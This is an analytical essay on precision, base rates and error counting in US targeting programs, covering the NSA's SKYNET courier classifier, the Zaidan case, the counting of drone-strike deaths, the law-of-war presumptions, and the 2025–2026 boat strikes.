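To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in those reports, and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. A report containing the word may be about someone who only phoned a courier, or whom an informant wrongly accused of being one. And by keeping only phones with those travel patterns, the analysts selected examples that fitted their own idea of a courier. The software would then have learned that idea, whether or not it was right.

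Adding these phones produced the figure of 0.008%, or about eight of the 100,000 random phones. Because that count is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16 in 100,000, which would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 phones falsely flagged nationwide. The analysts would have needed to test millions of phones to demonstrate a rate low enough for 95% precision.

Another of the analysts' measures got worse when they added the phones from the reports. This measure, the average of the reciprocals of the held-out couriers' ranks (1 for first place, 1/2 for second), fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. Their closing slide lists the 0.008% and then an average of about 1/10, but the two numbers belong to different versions of the software.

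The analysts counted every flagged phone in the random sample as a false alarm, but some may have belonged to couriers, so the software may have been more precise than the table shows. With 1,000 couriers in the country, this hardly matters, because 100,000 random phones would include only about two of theirs. With 5,000, correcting for this would raise the precision in the table from 36% to 57%.

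The analysts had no ground truth for the other 55 million phones, so they counted how many of the top-scoring phones the NSA already had under surveillance. There were 21 in the top 500 and 6 in the top 100. Picking phones at random would have produced fewer than one in either group. The analysts took this to mean they were "on the right track".

The result shows that the scores weren't random, but being under surveillance is a poor proxy for being a courier. The part of the list visible in the slides includes alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". By the analysts' own baseline, the NSA was already watching about one Pakistani phone in 800. If that rate holds for all 55 million phones, the NSA was watching roughly 70,000, far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda's leaders could have had.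 The other 479 phones in the top 500 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to truck drivers. The full deck, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), presents "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" as a discovery, but the software had been looking for such patterns in the first place.

The number of watched phones in the top 500 also rose from 5 to 21 when the analysts added the phones from the reports to the training data. The NSA was probably already watching many of those phones. Unless the analysts removed them before scoring the whole country, some of the 21 may have been phones the software was trained on.

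### The case of Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts illustrated SKYNET's abilities with Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. A phone that was probably his had the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide about him showed his photograph and a number from the US terrorist watch list, and described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either.

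He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another tape at his office gate. A reporter with such sources travels to the places where militants live and takes calls from people who don't want to be traced. The software may even have detected real contact with al-Qaeda's couriers, but that would not make him a member of al-Qaeda.

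Neither the NSA nor the Director of National Intelligence would explain why the government had listed Zaidan, so outsiders can't rule out that it had other evidence. The public evidence suggests that he was the journalist he appeared to be. In letters that US forces took from bin Laden's house, bin Laden treated him as one, telling his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary and to keep him from interviewing the family. Bin Laden also worried that someone might be tracking Zaidan to find al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, vouched for Zaidan and said that by the NSA's standard any journalist who had spent time with the group would be suspect. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan asked why such meetings were acceptable for Bergen but suspicious for a non-Westerner.

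He was unlikely to be the only one. The press-freedom group CPJ (2015) pointed out that journalists in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants. Some of those reporters will share features with couriers for the same reason Zaidan did. The 100,000 random phones in the NSA's test would have included few journalists or none, so the test provided almost no information about how often the software flagged them.

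### Did a high score lead to a strike?

The slides don't support some critics' suggestion that SKYNET had killed people. The Reasoner wrote that even a low error rate could lead to "thousands and thousands of false-positive executions". But the slides describe an experiment with "preliminary" findings and contain nothing about what happened to the owners of the flagged phones. As Popular Science observed, the government can't have treated every match as a target, since by its count US drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false positives. The strikes had also peaked in 2010, two years before the analysts presented these results.

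A list that is far too imprecise for choosing people to kill can still be excellent for finding leads. If one flagged phone in ten belongs to a courier, an analyst has to investigate about ten phones to find one, compared with 55,000 without the software. A courier is also worth more to an intelligence agency alive, because he can lead it to his employer. The CIA found bin Laden's house by using calling patterns to track a courier. The analysts seem to have intended the list for finding leads, since they reported the share of watched phones among the top 100, which matters mainly to people who plan to work down a ranked list. Their use of this figure also counts against the claim that nobody at the NSA had noticed the base-rate problem, which many readers found hard to believe, as The Reasoner admits.

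Zaidan went to court to find out whether his score had put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, but found it mere speculation that everyone it identified was also on a kill list. She noted that he had not alleged a strike on anyone on the SKYNET list. The lack of such an allegation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the list is secret and Zaidan had no way to learn who else was on it.

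A district court at first let Zaidan's co-plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five air attacks in Syria, continue his case. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) noted that he might then be able to seek information about his alleged listing. But an appeals court dismissed his case too, according to Klehm's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* (2021), so no court examined how the government moved from suspicion to a strike. Zaidan is alive, and Jordan Daily reported that he became media adviser to Syria's president in August 2025. He still held the post a year later, according to Eyon's *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency's relaunch* (2026).

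Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. His remark doesn't link SKYNET to any strike, but it makes it hard to believe that such records played no part in targeting. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* gives the most likely account, in which programs like SKYNET supply one source of information among several and people make the final decision. Informants and air controllers also make mistakes, and the law doesn't rule out a source just because it is sometimes wrong. The danger is that an uncertain score enters a file and later readers treat it as a fact.

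### When targets are not rare

The base-rate problem shrinks or disappears where a large share of the people under observation are fighters. A much cruder classifier than SKYNET might flag half of all fighters and 5% of civilians, a likelihood ratio of 10. If troops under attack used it on 100 people in front of them, 80 of whom were fighters, it would flag 40 fighters and 1 civilian, a precision of 98%. In a town of 100,000 people with 100 fighters, it would flag 50 fighters and 4,995 civilians, a precision of 1%. Strikes in support of Somali troops were easier cases partly for this reason.

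Good results from a battlefield therefore don't justify using the same classifier elsewhere. Commanders can also misjudge what share of the people in view are fighters. If an attacker believes the share is 80% when it is really 5%, he will be 98% sure that a person this classifier flags is a fighter, but he will be right only about a third of the time. The Special Forces team in Uruzgan had a sound reason to expect an attack near Khod, but it extended that expectation to a convoy several miles away.

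Analysts can raise the base rate by searching a smaller group, such as phones that have been in contact with a known militant. SKYNET's designers chose not to, because they wanted to find couriers who couldn't be found through such contacts. Suppose such a filter had left 55,000 phones, 500 of which belonged to couriers. If the software had kept its false positive rate of 0.008%, it would have flagged 250 couriers and about 4 other people.

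The software would probably not have kept that rate, though. The innocent people who remain after such a filter are the militants' relatives, neighbours and interviewers, who resemble couriers much more than the average Pakistani does. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would flag 1,090 innocent people's phones along with the 250 belonging to couriers, giving a precision of 19%. The NSA's first detector had already had a similar problem when the analysts removed the easier comparisons.

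### When another check helps

A list that is 90% wrong can still lead to accurate decisions if someone checks it well enough. If the country had 1,000 couriers, SKYNET would flag 500 of them and 4,400 other people. A check that approves 90% of real couriers and 10% of everyone else has a likelihood ratio of 9, and it would reduce the list to 450 couriers and 440 others. If several such checks make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply, so a second check would leave 405 couriers and 44 others.

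| | Couriers left | Others left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET's flags | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| After one check | 450 | 440 | 51% |
| After two checks | 405 | 44 | 90% |
| After three checks | about 365 | about 4 | 99% |

Three fairly ordinary checks reduce the share of wrong targets more than any plausible improvement to the software alone could have. They also raise the miss rate, so that by the end nearly two-thirds of the 1,000 couriers have escaped.

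The benefit of a second check depends on the two analysts making independent mistakes. Their mistakes are not independent if both study the same phone records, even if they work in separate buildings. The 440 innocent people who pass the first check have records that look like a courier's, so the second analyst is likely to approve most of them too. If he approves 90% of them and 90% of the couriers, the list shrinks to 405 couriers and 396 innocent people. The second approval therefore leaves precision at 51%.

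New data, like an additional trait, adds little if it has the same innocent cause as the old. Wolf distinguishes between reviewing a computer's proposals by rechecking the data it used and by applying a feature it hasn't used. The second adds more, but it can still repeat an old error. Suppose an informant confirms that a man whose phone records resemble a courier's does meet members of al-Qaeda. That would be strong additional evidence for most people, but it adds almost nothing if the man is a journalist who covers al-Qaeda, because his work explains both the phone records and the meetings.

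Zaidan apparently had his watch-list number before SKYNET scored him. An analyst could easily have taken the high score and the earlier listing as two sources in agreement. But if the government had listed him because of his contacts with militants, both the listing and the score resulted from his reporting. The most useful check would have been one that could distinguish a courier from a reporter, such as finding out his occupation. The analysts had noted that he worked for Al Jazeera, just below the text identifying him as a member of al-Qaeda.

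## Who counted as a target, and when was that decided?

An analyst who learns before a strike that a suspect is a reporter can take him off the target list. After a strike, someone has to decide whether each person killed was an enemy, and that decision determines whether the strike counts as a mistake. A fair test of a classifier needs *ground truth*, the correct class of each case, established independently of the classifier. US officials often lacked this information about the people they killed and, by several accounts, assumed that unidentified men were enemies.

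### The rule for counting the dead

In May 2012 Becker and Shane reported that Obama had accepted a disputed CIA method for counting civilian deaths. Several administration officials told them that the agency in effect counted every *military-age male* in a strike zone as a combatant, unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death.

Suppose a missile kills ten people: one known militant, four unidentified fighters, and five people who were not fighters (three local men, a woman and a small child). Five of the ten were lawful targets, so the strike's precision was 50%. Under the reported rule, officials would record eight militants and two civilians, a precision of 80%. If they instead counted everyone as a civilian unless they had evidence against that person, they would record one militant and nine civilians, a precision of 10%. Both records would be wrong. A record of what the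 officials knew would list one militant, two civilians and seven men of unknown status.

The rule hides the mistakes signature strikes are most likely to produce. Operators looked for women and children and sometimes held fire when they saw them, so the civilians they mistook for militants would mostly have been men. Almost any signature would therefore have looked reliable when checked against the official count.

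Becker and Shane had described a way of counting the dead, but critics often took it for a rule about whom the CIA could attack. Gabor Rona of the advocacy group Human Rights First told ProPublica that he had never heard of anything like the idea that a person's age and location could "make you targetable". The counting method could also affect how strikes were approved. Obama wanted to decide personally on any CIA strike that lacked a "near certainty" of killing no civilians. If unidentified men did not count as civilians, a strike expected to kill only such men would pass that test and not need his decision. Becker and Shane wrote that the counting method "did little to box him in", though they did not describe any strike that officials had approved on this reasoning.

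US military doctrine does not define "military-age male", as Zenko points out, although soldiers have used the term since at least the Vietnam War. Former secretary of state Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam, recalled that helicopter pilots would fire in front of a suspicious-looking peasant and treat any movement as a sign of hostile intent. In parts of Afghanistan, troops could require any male between 15 and 70 to submit to a biometric scan.

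The CIA was already relying on passengers' sex when it decided to fire on a car in Yemen in 2002. The women travelling with al-Harithi had taken a second car, and a US official said that otherwise "we wouldn't have fired". Zenko also recounts that when Obama first learned of signature strikes, the CIA's deputy director told him the agency could see many military-age males "associated with terrorist activity" but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me," but he kept the practice.

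### Were the men beside a militant probably militants too?

Officials defended the count to Becker and Shane as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a top al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good". One called al-Qaeda "an insular, paranoid organization" and said that innocent neighbours do not hitch rides to the border in trucks full of guns and bombs.

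A week later, an official gave ProPublica a narrower version, saying the newspaper's account was "not wrong" for a group of fighting-age males in a house where the United States knew that people were making explosives or plotting an attack. In that case, officials assumed that all of them were involved.

This is a claim about probability, and it is much stronger for the bomb-maker's house than for "an area of known terrorist activity", which could be a whole valley. Even for the house, it doesn't justify the count. Suppose 95% of the men in such houses are involved. Officials who kill 100 of them should expect that about five were not, even if they can't say which five. By assuming that each man was involved, they record no such deaths. An assumption this accurate may be a reasonable basis for a decision, but officials can't use it to measure how often they were wrong.

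The hostages killed in January 2015 are a counterexample to what the official had told ProPublica: "If you're there with them, they know you, they trust you." Weinstein and Lo Porto were there because al-Qaeda was holding them captive. The US government eventually identified both men, but it already knew they were missing. A Pakistani captive whom no government was looking for would have been much less likely to be cleared.

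Some officials outside the CIA took similar objections to the White House. One called the method "guilt by association" and complained about colleagues who said that "there were seven guys, so they must all be militants". The official added, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

ProPublica could not establish whether the method was new, or whether it applied to military strikes as well as the CIA's. Senator Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he knew of no change in how the government counted bodies, and that his committee should hear about any such change.

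### "Enemy killed in action"

The military used a similar default in Afghanistan, according to the source of the Drone Papers, a set of classified documents that The Intercept published in October 2015. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* covers Operation Haymaker, a campaign in the country's north-east in 2012 and 2013. Every mission was meant to find one particular person, so these were not signature strikes. If US forces killed or captured that person, they recorded a *jackpot*. They recorded the dead as *EKIA*, "enemy killed in action". In one five-month period, they counted 155 EKIA from airstrikes but only 19 jackpots.

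The source, who had worked on such missions, said the military applied the EKIA label unless it had evidence that a dead person was not a military-age male or was not an unlawful combatant. He conceded that women and children might sometimes receive the label, but thought the people killed in Haymaker were more likely men and teenage boys who had been near a target.

That description of the rule comes from one anonymous source. The slides contain the label and the totals but no instructions for applying the label, and the special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment. But one document supports his account, because it records an enemy death before anyone had confirmed who had died.

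On 30 October 2012 the military requested permission to kill Qari Munib, whom it described as a Taliban subcommander in Kunar province. It rated its confidence between 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale. Within a week a Reaper drone was circling a compound where Munib was known to sleep and US forces had detected a signal linked to him. Five military-age males were in the area. Analysts matched the signal to a man in a robe and a white cap, and the drone crew killed him. The military's summary of the operation listed one EKIA (enemy killed in action), with the "jackpot", or confirmation that the dead man was the intended target, still "pending".

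Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the previous day. The announcement may have been a cover story for the drone strike. Or Munib may have survived the strike and died in a later operation, in which case the man in the white cap was somebody else. The main reason to consider that man an enemy would then have been the mistaken belief that he was Munib. Under the rule the source described, he would still have counted as an enemy killed in action unless somebody proved otherwise.

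A false accusation sometimes becomes true after forces act on it. A chart of Munib's associates included Haji Matin, a timber trader from the Korengal Valley. Early in the war, a business rival had wrongly told the Americans that Matin was a militant. US forces bombed his house, killing several of his relatives, and later took over one of his lumberyards as an outpost. Matin became a formidable insurgent leader. Anyone who later checked the accusation against his record would have marked it correct, though it was false when the rival made it.

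### Did later statements answer the report?

The administration responded in May 2013, in a footnote to the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, a public summary of its rules for strikes outside war zones. It wrote that men of military age may be non-combatants and denied that officials deemed "all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" to be combatants.

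The footnote does not contradict what the official had told ProPublica, although an article on Common Dreams (2013) treated it as if it did. The official was talking about men in a house with a bomb-maker, not about every man near every target. The footnote does not contradict Becker and Shane either, because the rule they reported had an exception for men whom intelligence later cleared. If officials had cleared one man in a hundred, they could truthfully have denied that they counted all of them as combatants. To deny the default, they would have had to state how they classified a man about whom they knew nothing.

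The footnote also left unclear how officials had counted earlier deaths. The White House described standards that were "either already in place or will be transitioned into place over time". The rules excluded areas of active hostilities, so they did not cover the EKIA label in Afghanistan.

Childress and Boghani (2015), in *Why the U.S. Doesn't Always Know Who It's Killing in Drone Strikes*, objected that the summary never clarified who was a combatant or a non-combatant. The summary did define non-combatants as people whom international law protects from attack, but this leaves open whom the law protects. The definition excluded members of enemy forces, people taking part in the fighting, and anyone "targetable in the exercise of national self-defense". The White House did not explain who might belong to the last group.

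In July 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence repeated the denial in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. It also stated that its estimate of non-combatant deaths included people for whom there was "an insufficient basis" to conclude that they were combatants. If officials applied this default consistently, it was the opposite of the rule reported in 2012.

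The office also gave examples of evidence that could show someone was a member of an armed group: doing work like that of a regular soldier, giving or taking orders, or performing acts that "reliably connote meaningful integration into the group". These are much better criteria than age and location, but the office did not say how much evidence was sufficient, or whether being found with a known militant could be enough.

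The office's totals give some reason for doubt. It classed at least 2,372 of the dead as combatants and at most 116 as non-combatants, so non-combatants made up less than 5% of the total, even though that group was supposed to include the undetermined cases. Yet officials admitted the same day that they often did not know for sure who was among the dead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama administration says 64 to 116 civilians killed in drone strikes* (2016). Both statements can be true, because analysts can sometimes establish that a man is a fighter without learning his name, but only if the analysts reached a firm conclusion about nearly all of the dead.

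The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) reports that former military and intelligence officials had confirmed that week that the old practice existed until recently. Most likely, officials did use the default reported in 2012 and later abandoned or weakened it, on a date the government has never given.

### What the law presumes

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets the opposite default by requiring attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The Intercept (2015) counted 174 countries that had ratified the treaty. The United States has not, and the treaty covers wars between states rather than campaigns against armed groups, so Article 50 did not directly bind US forces in the drone campaigns. The dispute is about whether the same presumption is part of customary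 law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

Article 50 governs the decision to attack, not how a government counts the dead. But a government that followed both Article 50 and the reported counting rule would have to presume that an unknown man was a civilian when deciding whether to attack, and then presume that he had been a combatant if the strike killed him.

The Pentagon long rejected the presumption. The December 2016 edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that it was customary law, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. Another post from the institute reports that the manual's drafters thought a presumption would demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. They did prohibit attacks on civilians based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations"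 about whether they might be targets. That rules out attacking on a guess, but it gives a commander no guidance when the evidence is real but weak.

On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position and adopted a presumption of civilian status in its Law of War Manual. The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, said in the announcement that the new text gave "greater clarity" on protecting civilians. But a military lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute said that every practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change. He argued that some doubt almost always remains in targeting, and that the manual does not specify how much certainty is enough to overcome the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, found the revisions significant but confusing to implement.

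The lawyer's complaint is fair. In classifier terms, the presumption determines the result when there is no evidence, but it doesn't set the threshold. Two commanders could both presume that a man is a civilian, but one could change his mind at a 60% probability that the man is a combatant while the other waited for 95%.

| Rule | Decision it governs | Default for an unidentified man | What overturns the default |
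|---|---|---|---|
| CIA count, as reported in 2012 | Recording a death | Combatant | Explicit intelligence that clears him |
| EKIA, as the source described it | Recording a death | Enemy | Evidence that he was not of military age or not a combatant |
| ODNI's stated method, 2016 | Recording a death | Non-combatant | A sufficient basis, not defined |
| Article 50 | Attacking | Civilian | Removal of the doubt |
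| Law of War Manual, 2016 | Attacking | None | Does not apply; an attack needs more than speculation |
| Law of War Manual, 2023 | Attacking | Civilian | Enough information, with no amount specified |

### Categories that can stretch

A government can also reclassify mistakes as successes by widening its definition of a target. Suppose a series of strikes kills 20 members of al-Qaeda, 50 fighters from local armed groups and 30 civilians. If only al-Qaeda's members are lawful targets, precision is 20%. If officials decide that the local groups are al-Qaeda's allies in the war, precision rises to 70%, even though the strikes killed the same people and nobody has learned anything new about them.

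In April 2012 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in a speech quoted by Common Dreams (2012) that members of al-Qaeda "or its associated forces" were legitimate military targets. Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, had defined associated forces that February as organised armed groups that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and were at war with the United States or its coalition partners. The definition set a real test, but outsiders could not apply it without knowing which groups the government thought met it. Childress and Boghani noted that the 2013 rules did not identify these groups, and that the United States had also attacked militants who were fighting the governments of Pakistan and Yemen.

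Officials may have good reasons to add a group to the list of enemies. If a group allied with al-Qaeda starts attacking US troops, its members become lawful targets because the facts have changed. But if officials add a group after killing its members, or keep the list secret, nobody can tell whether they added it because it had become an enemy or because they wanted to count past errors as correct strikes.

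The CIA used an even looser label, "other militants", in its internal reports on Pakistan when it could not determine which group a dead person belonged to. The label covered about one in four of those killed between September 2010 and October 2011, according to NBC Los Angeles' *CIA Didn't Always Know Who Drone Strikes Killed*, which summarises Engel and Windrem's investigation. Some of these people may have been fighting when they died, which would have made them lawful targets whatever their affiliation. For the rest, the label is hard to reconcile with the legal test of membership, because the CIA could not say whose forces they belonged to. "Unknown" would have been more accurate, and it would have shown readers of the reports how many cases remained unresolved.

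### The boat strikes

Since September 2025, the United States has been killing people on boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. The government created this category of target shortly before the strikes began. *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels* (Ceder and Sullivan, 2025) records attacks in both the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

For decades the US Coast Guard had stopped suspected smugglers, searched their boats and arrested them. In February 2025 the State Department listed several Latin American gangs and cartels as terrorist organisations, which allows the government to freeze assets and prosecute supporters but does not authorise killing. On 2 September US forces destroyed a boat and killed 11 people, whom President Donald Trump called members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. About a month later the administration notified Congress that the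 United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels and that the smugglers it had already killed in the first strikes were "unlawful combatants".

Pentagon officials did not claim to know who was on board. After a briefing on 30 October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said they had told members of Congress that they did not need to positively identify the people on a boat before attacking it. She also said the administration had not put survivors on trial partly because it could not meet the burden of proof.

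The public statements follow the same pattern. When Southern Command, which runs US operations in the region, announced the strike of 30 November 2026, it cited "established narco-trafficking routes" and intelligence that confirmed "the vessel's active involvement in narco-trafficking". Both pieces of evidence concern the boat. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that Southern Command nevertheless called all six dead "narco-terrorists", without giving their names or nationalities. The strike was the 73rd the military had disclosed. The Associated Press then counted at least 246 dead in total, and UPI at least 249. After another strike killed two people in December, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the total at at least 248.

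Reporters have identified only a few of the dead. In November 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation from the Venezuelan coast, where relatives and neighbours said the dead men they knew had been running drugs. But most were on their first or second trip, for $500 or more, and were not leaders of a cartel or gang. They included a fisherman, a bus driver and a career criminal. For this small group, the military was right that the boats carried drugs, but its description of the people on them was wrong or at least misleading. In other cases families deny any smuggling. Relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two men from Trinidad who died in a strike in October 2025, say they were travelling home from Venezuela, where they had been fishing and doing farm work. The families sued the US government in a federal court in Massachusetts in January 2026.

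The United States has treated survivors inconsistently. Two men lived through the first missile on 2 September and were clinging to the wreckage when US forces attacked again and killed them. The administration defended the second strike as a lawful attack on the boat. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. Six weeks later the navy rescued two survivors of another strike and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there. It is hard to see why the United States returned both men within days if they were enemy fighters in a war.

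The government's legal case depends on that war existing. According to press accounts of a classified Justice Department opinion, its lawyers reasoned that the cartels use drug money to pay for armed violence against US allies. On that reasoning, the United States could defend those allies and treat the drugs as a military target because they finance the enemy. Officials also point to the tens of thousands of Americans who die from overdoses each year. Critics, including many former military lawyers, answer that selling a dangerous product is a crime, not an armed attack. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires an organised enemy and sustained fighting, and the cartels had not been fighting US forces. Without an armed conflict, the stricter peacetime rules on killing apply. The critics have the stronger argument under the usual legal test, because before September 2025 there were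 no hostilities between the two sides for smugglers to take part in.

The boat campaign resembles signature strikes in how the military chooses whom to kill. It attacks a vessel because of its route and behaviour, without being able to name the people aboard, and afterwards gives them all the same label. The intelligence can be correct about the boat but wrong about a passenger, such as the possible trafficking victims, as it was with the compound that held Weinstein and Lo Porto.

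But in Pakistan the main uncertainty was whether a man belonged to an enemy force. If the critics are right about the law, the government could correctly identify every person on the boats as a smuggler and still have no lawful target. Each of them would be a false positive under the legal test, and better intelligence would not change that.

Instead of destroying a boat, the attackers can have the Coast Guard stop it, search it and let the crew go if there are no drugs aboard. The CIA rarely had such an alternative in Pakistan's tribal areas. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, said in October 2025 that the Coast Guard finds no drugs on about a quarter of the boats it boards. The military's error rate could be lower, because it may demand stronger evidence before destroying a boat than the Coast Guard does before boarding one.

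## How did the reported error rates stay so low?

Nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate for the boat strikes, because the military hasn't identified the dead. For some earlier campaigns, leaked records contain the government's own figures. In Operation Haymaker, the Afghan campaign in which US forces labelled the unidentified dead as enemies, the airstrikes had a success rate of 70%. That figure comes from a table published by The Intercept, which covers five months of 2012 and records 27 US airstrikes, 155 people killed and 19 jackpots. The 70% is jackpots divided by strikes. Dividing jackpots by people killed gives about 12%.

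Both percentages are correct, but the 70% would have been the same if the strikes had killed 1,900 people. An officer who judged the campaign by that figure had no reason to prefer a strike that killed one man to a strike that killed ten.

The table does not make clear whether the 155 include the jackpots. If they do, as The Intercept assumed in an illustrated glossary, 136 of the 155 dead were not the intended targets. If they don't, 174 people died and 11% of them were the intended targets. A separate chart lists 219 dead and at least 35 jackpots over 14 months, or 16%, so the share of intended targets was low whichever figures are used.

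An unintended death is not necessarily a civilian death, though. ProPublica's *What You Need to Know About the Latest Drone Revelations* cautions that the figures don't show that all the other dead were innocent, and that it is "just not clear who they were". Some may have been the target's bodyguards or fellow fighters. Depending on how many were, the share of the dead who were lawful targets could be anywhere from about 12% to 100%, and the table can't narrow that range.

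*You Never Die Twice* (2014), by the campaign group Reprieve, makes a similar comparison for Pakistan and Yemen. It estimates that as many as 1,147 people, including militants, may have died in attempts to kill 41 men, or up to 28 for each man. Reprieve also found that each of the 41 had "died" more than three times on average before his actual death, which suggests that reports about who was under attack were often wrong. Such errors would cast doubt on both the government's claims of precision and Reprieve's own count, which depends on such reports.

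### Raids and airstrikes

In the same five months of Haymaker, US forces also carried out 27 ground raids. They captured 61 people, 13 of them jackpots, and killed two. By the military's formula, the raids succeeded 48% of the time and looked much worse than the airstrikes. But jackpots made up about 21% of the people captured or killed in the raids, a higher share than in the airstrikes.

Most of the people the soldiers seized were therefore also not the ones they had come for, but the military could question a prisoner and release him if he was the wrong man, which the formula did not account for.

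The comparison doesn't prove that raids could have replaced the strikes. Raids put soldiers at risk, and commanders may have chosen them for easier places. But Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan under contract to the US military, found the same ordering in a larger set of operations. Drone strikes were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft, and raids killed civilians at a much lower rate than either.

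Another leaked document covers a year of missions by the special operations task force for all of Afghanistan. The task force recorded 14 incidents of civilian casualties in more than 1,800 night operations, or fewer than one in 100. But its soldiers fired shots in less than 9% of the missions, or about 160. If all 14 incidents involved gunfire, roughly one in 11 of those missions caused civilian casualties. The source who leaked the documents thought 14 was far too low, because the people who carried out the missions "make the numbers themselves".

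### One civilian in 600

The CIA's internal figures for Pakistan were lower still. Landay (2013), in *Obama’s drone war kills ‘others,’ not just al Qaida leaders*, reviewed top-secret intelligence reports for the McClatchy newspapers. By the reports' estimates, the CIA killed up to 482 people in the 12 months ending in September 2011. Analysts had "assessed" at least 265 of them to be Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists rather than senior al-Qaeda leaders. The reports listed one civilian death, on 22 April 2011.

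Engel and Windrem reviewed records of 114 strikes over 14 months, which included nearly all of the same period. The records listed about 600 dead, again including one civilian (about 0.17%), whom a source identified as the wife or girlfriend of an al-Qaeda leader. She was probably the civilian in the previous set of figures, so the two sets should not be added together.

Officials could hardly have known this so precisely. They had put about 150 of the 600 under the catch-all label "other militants". They were not always sure how many people had died, either, and one entry gives a toll of seven to ten. The entry for the March 2011 strike on the jirga lists 20 to 22 "other militants", while villagers counted 38 dead civilians. Three former senior officials told Engel and Windrem that some people in the White House worried that the CIA had probably ignored or missed mistakes when it counted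 the dead.

Outside accounts gave a higher toll for the strike that produced the one recorded civilian casualty. Woods and Serle (2013), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked the drone campaigns, wrote that the strike killed at least 25 people. Seven media organisations reported that it killed at least five civilians, three of them children. The Associated Press and the Bureau each sent investigators, who confirmed that women and children had died. A US official told CNN at the time that there was no evidence of civilian deaths "whatsoever".

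Two months later John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that drone strikes in Pakistan had not caused a single "collateral" death for almost a year. The government's records already contradicted him. The Bureau gave the administration a list of 45 civilians killed in that period, and an official replied that the United States had the most accurate information. Even Bill Roggio, the editor of the Long War Journal and a strong supporter of the drone campaign, questioned Brennan's claim, according to Truthout's *CIA Is Disputed on Civilian Toll in Drone Strikes*.

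In *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative*, Zenko wrote that a count of one civilian was plausible only if officials treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants. He had skimmed the records before Engel and Windrem interviewed him.

### True error and proven error

The rule for correcting the record could have produced such a figure without anybody lying. According to Engel and Windrem's sources, the CIA kept a dead person in the combatant category unless a preponderance of the evidence after the strike showed that he was a civilian. The error rate it reported was therefore the true error rate multiplied by the chance that somebody proved an error:

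reported error = true error × chance of proof

Suppose strikes kill 1,000 people, 300 of whom are civilians, and each civilian has a 2% chance of being proved to be a civilian. The record will then list about six civilians, so the reported error rate will be about 0.6% when the true rate is 30%.

| True share of civilians | Reported share if 2% of errors are proved | If 10% are proved | If 50% are proved |
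|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 0.6% | 3% | 15% |

You can't work out the true error rate from a reported one without knowing how likely a civilian death is to be proved. The CIA's 0.17% would fit a true rate of 1% if somebody proved about one civilian death in six, or 30% if they proved one in 180.

In 2012 the Associated Press asked villagers about ten drone attacks in Pakistan over the previous 18 months. They said about 70% of the dead were militants and the rest were civilians or tribal police. Most of those non-militants died in a strike on a jirga, and without that strike the share of militants was nearly 90%. If 10% to 30% of the CIA's 600 dead were not militants, the true number of non-militants killed was between 60 and 180, but the agency recorded one. Ten strikes are a small sample, and villagers may have had reasons to protect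 or accuse the dead. Still, they said most of the dead were militants, which makes it hard to dismiss them as propagandists for the other side.

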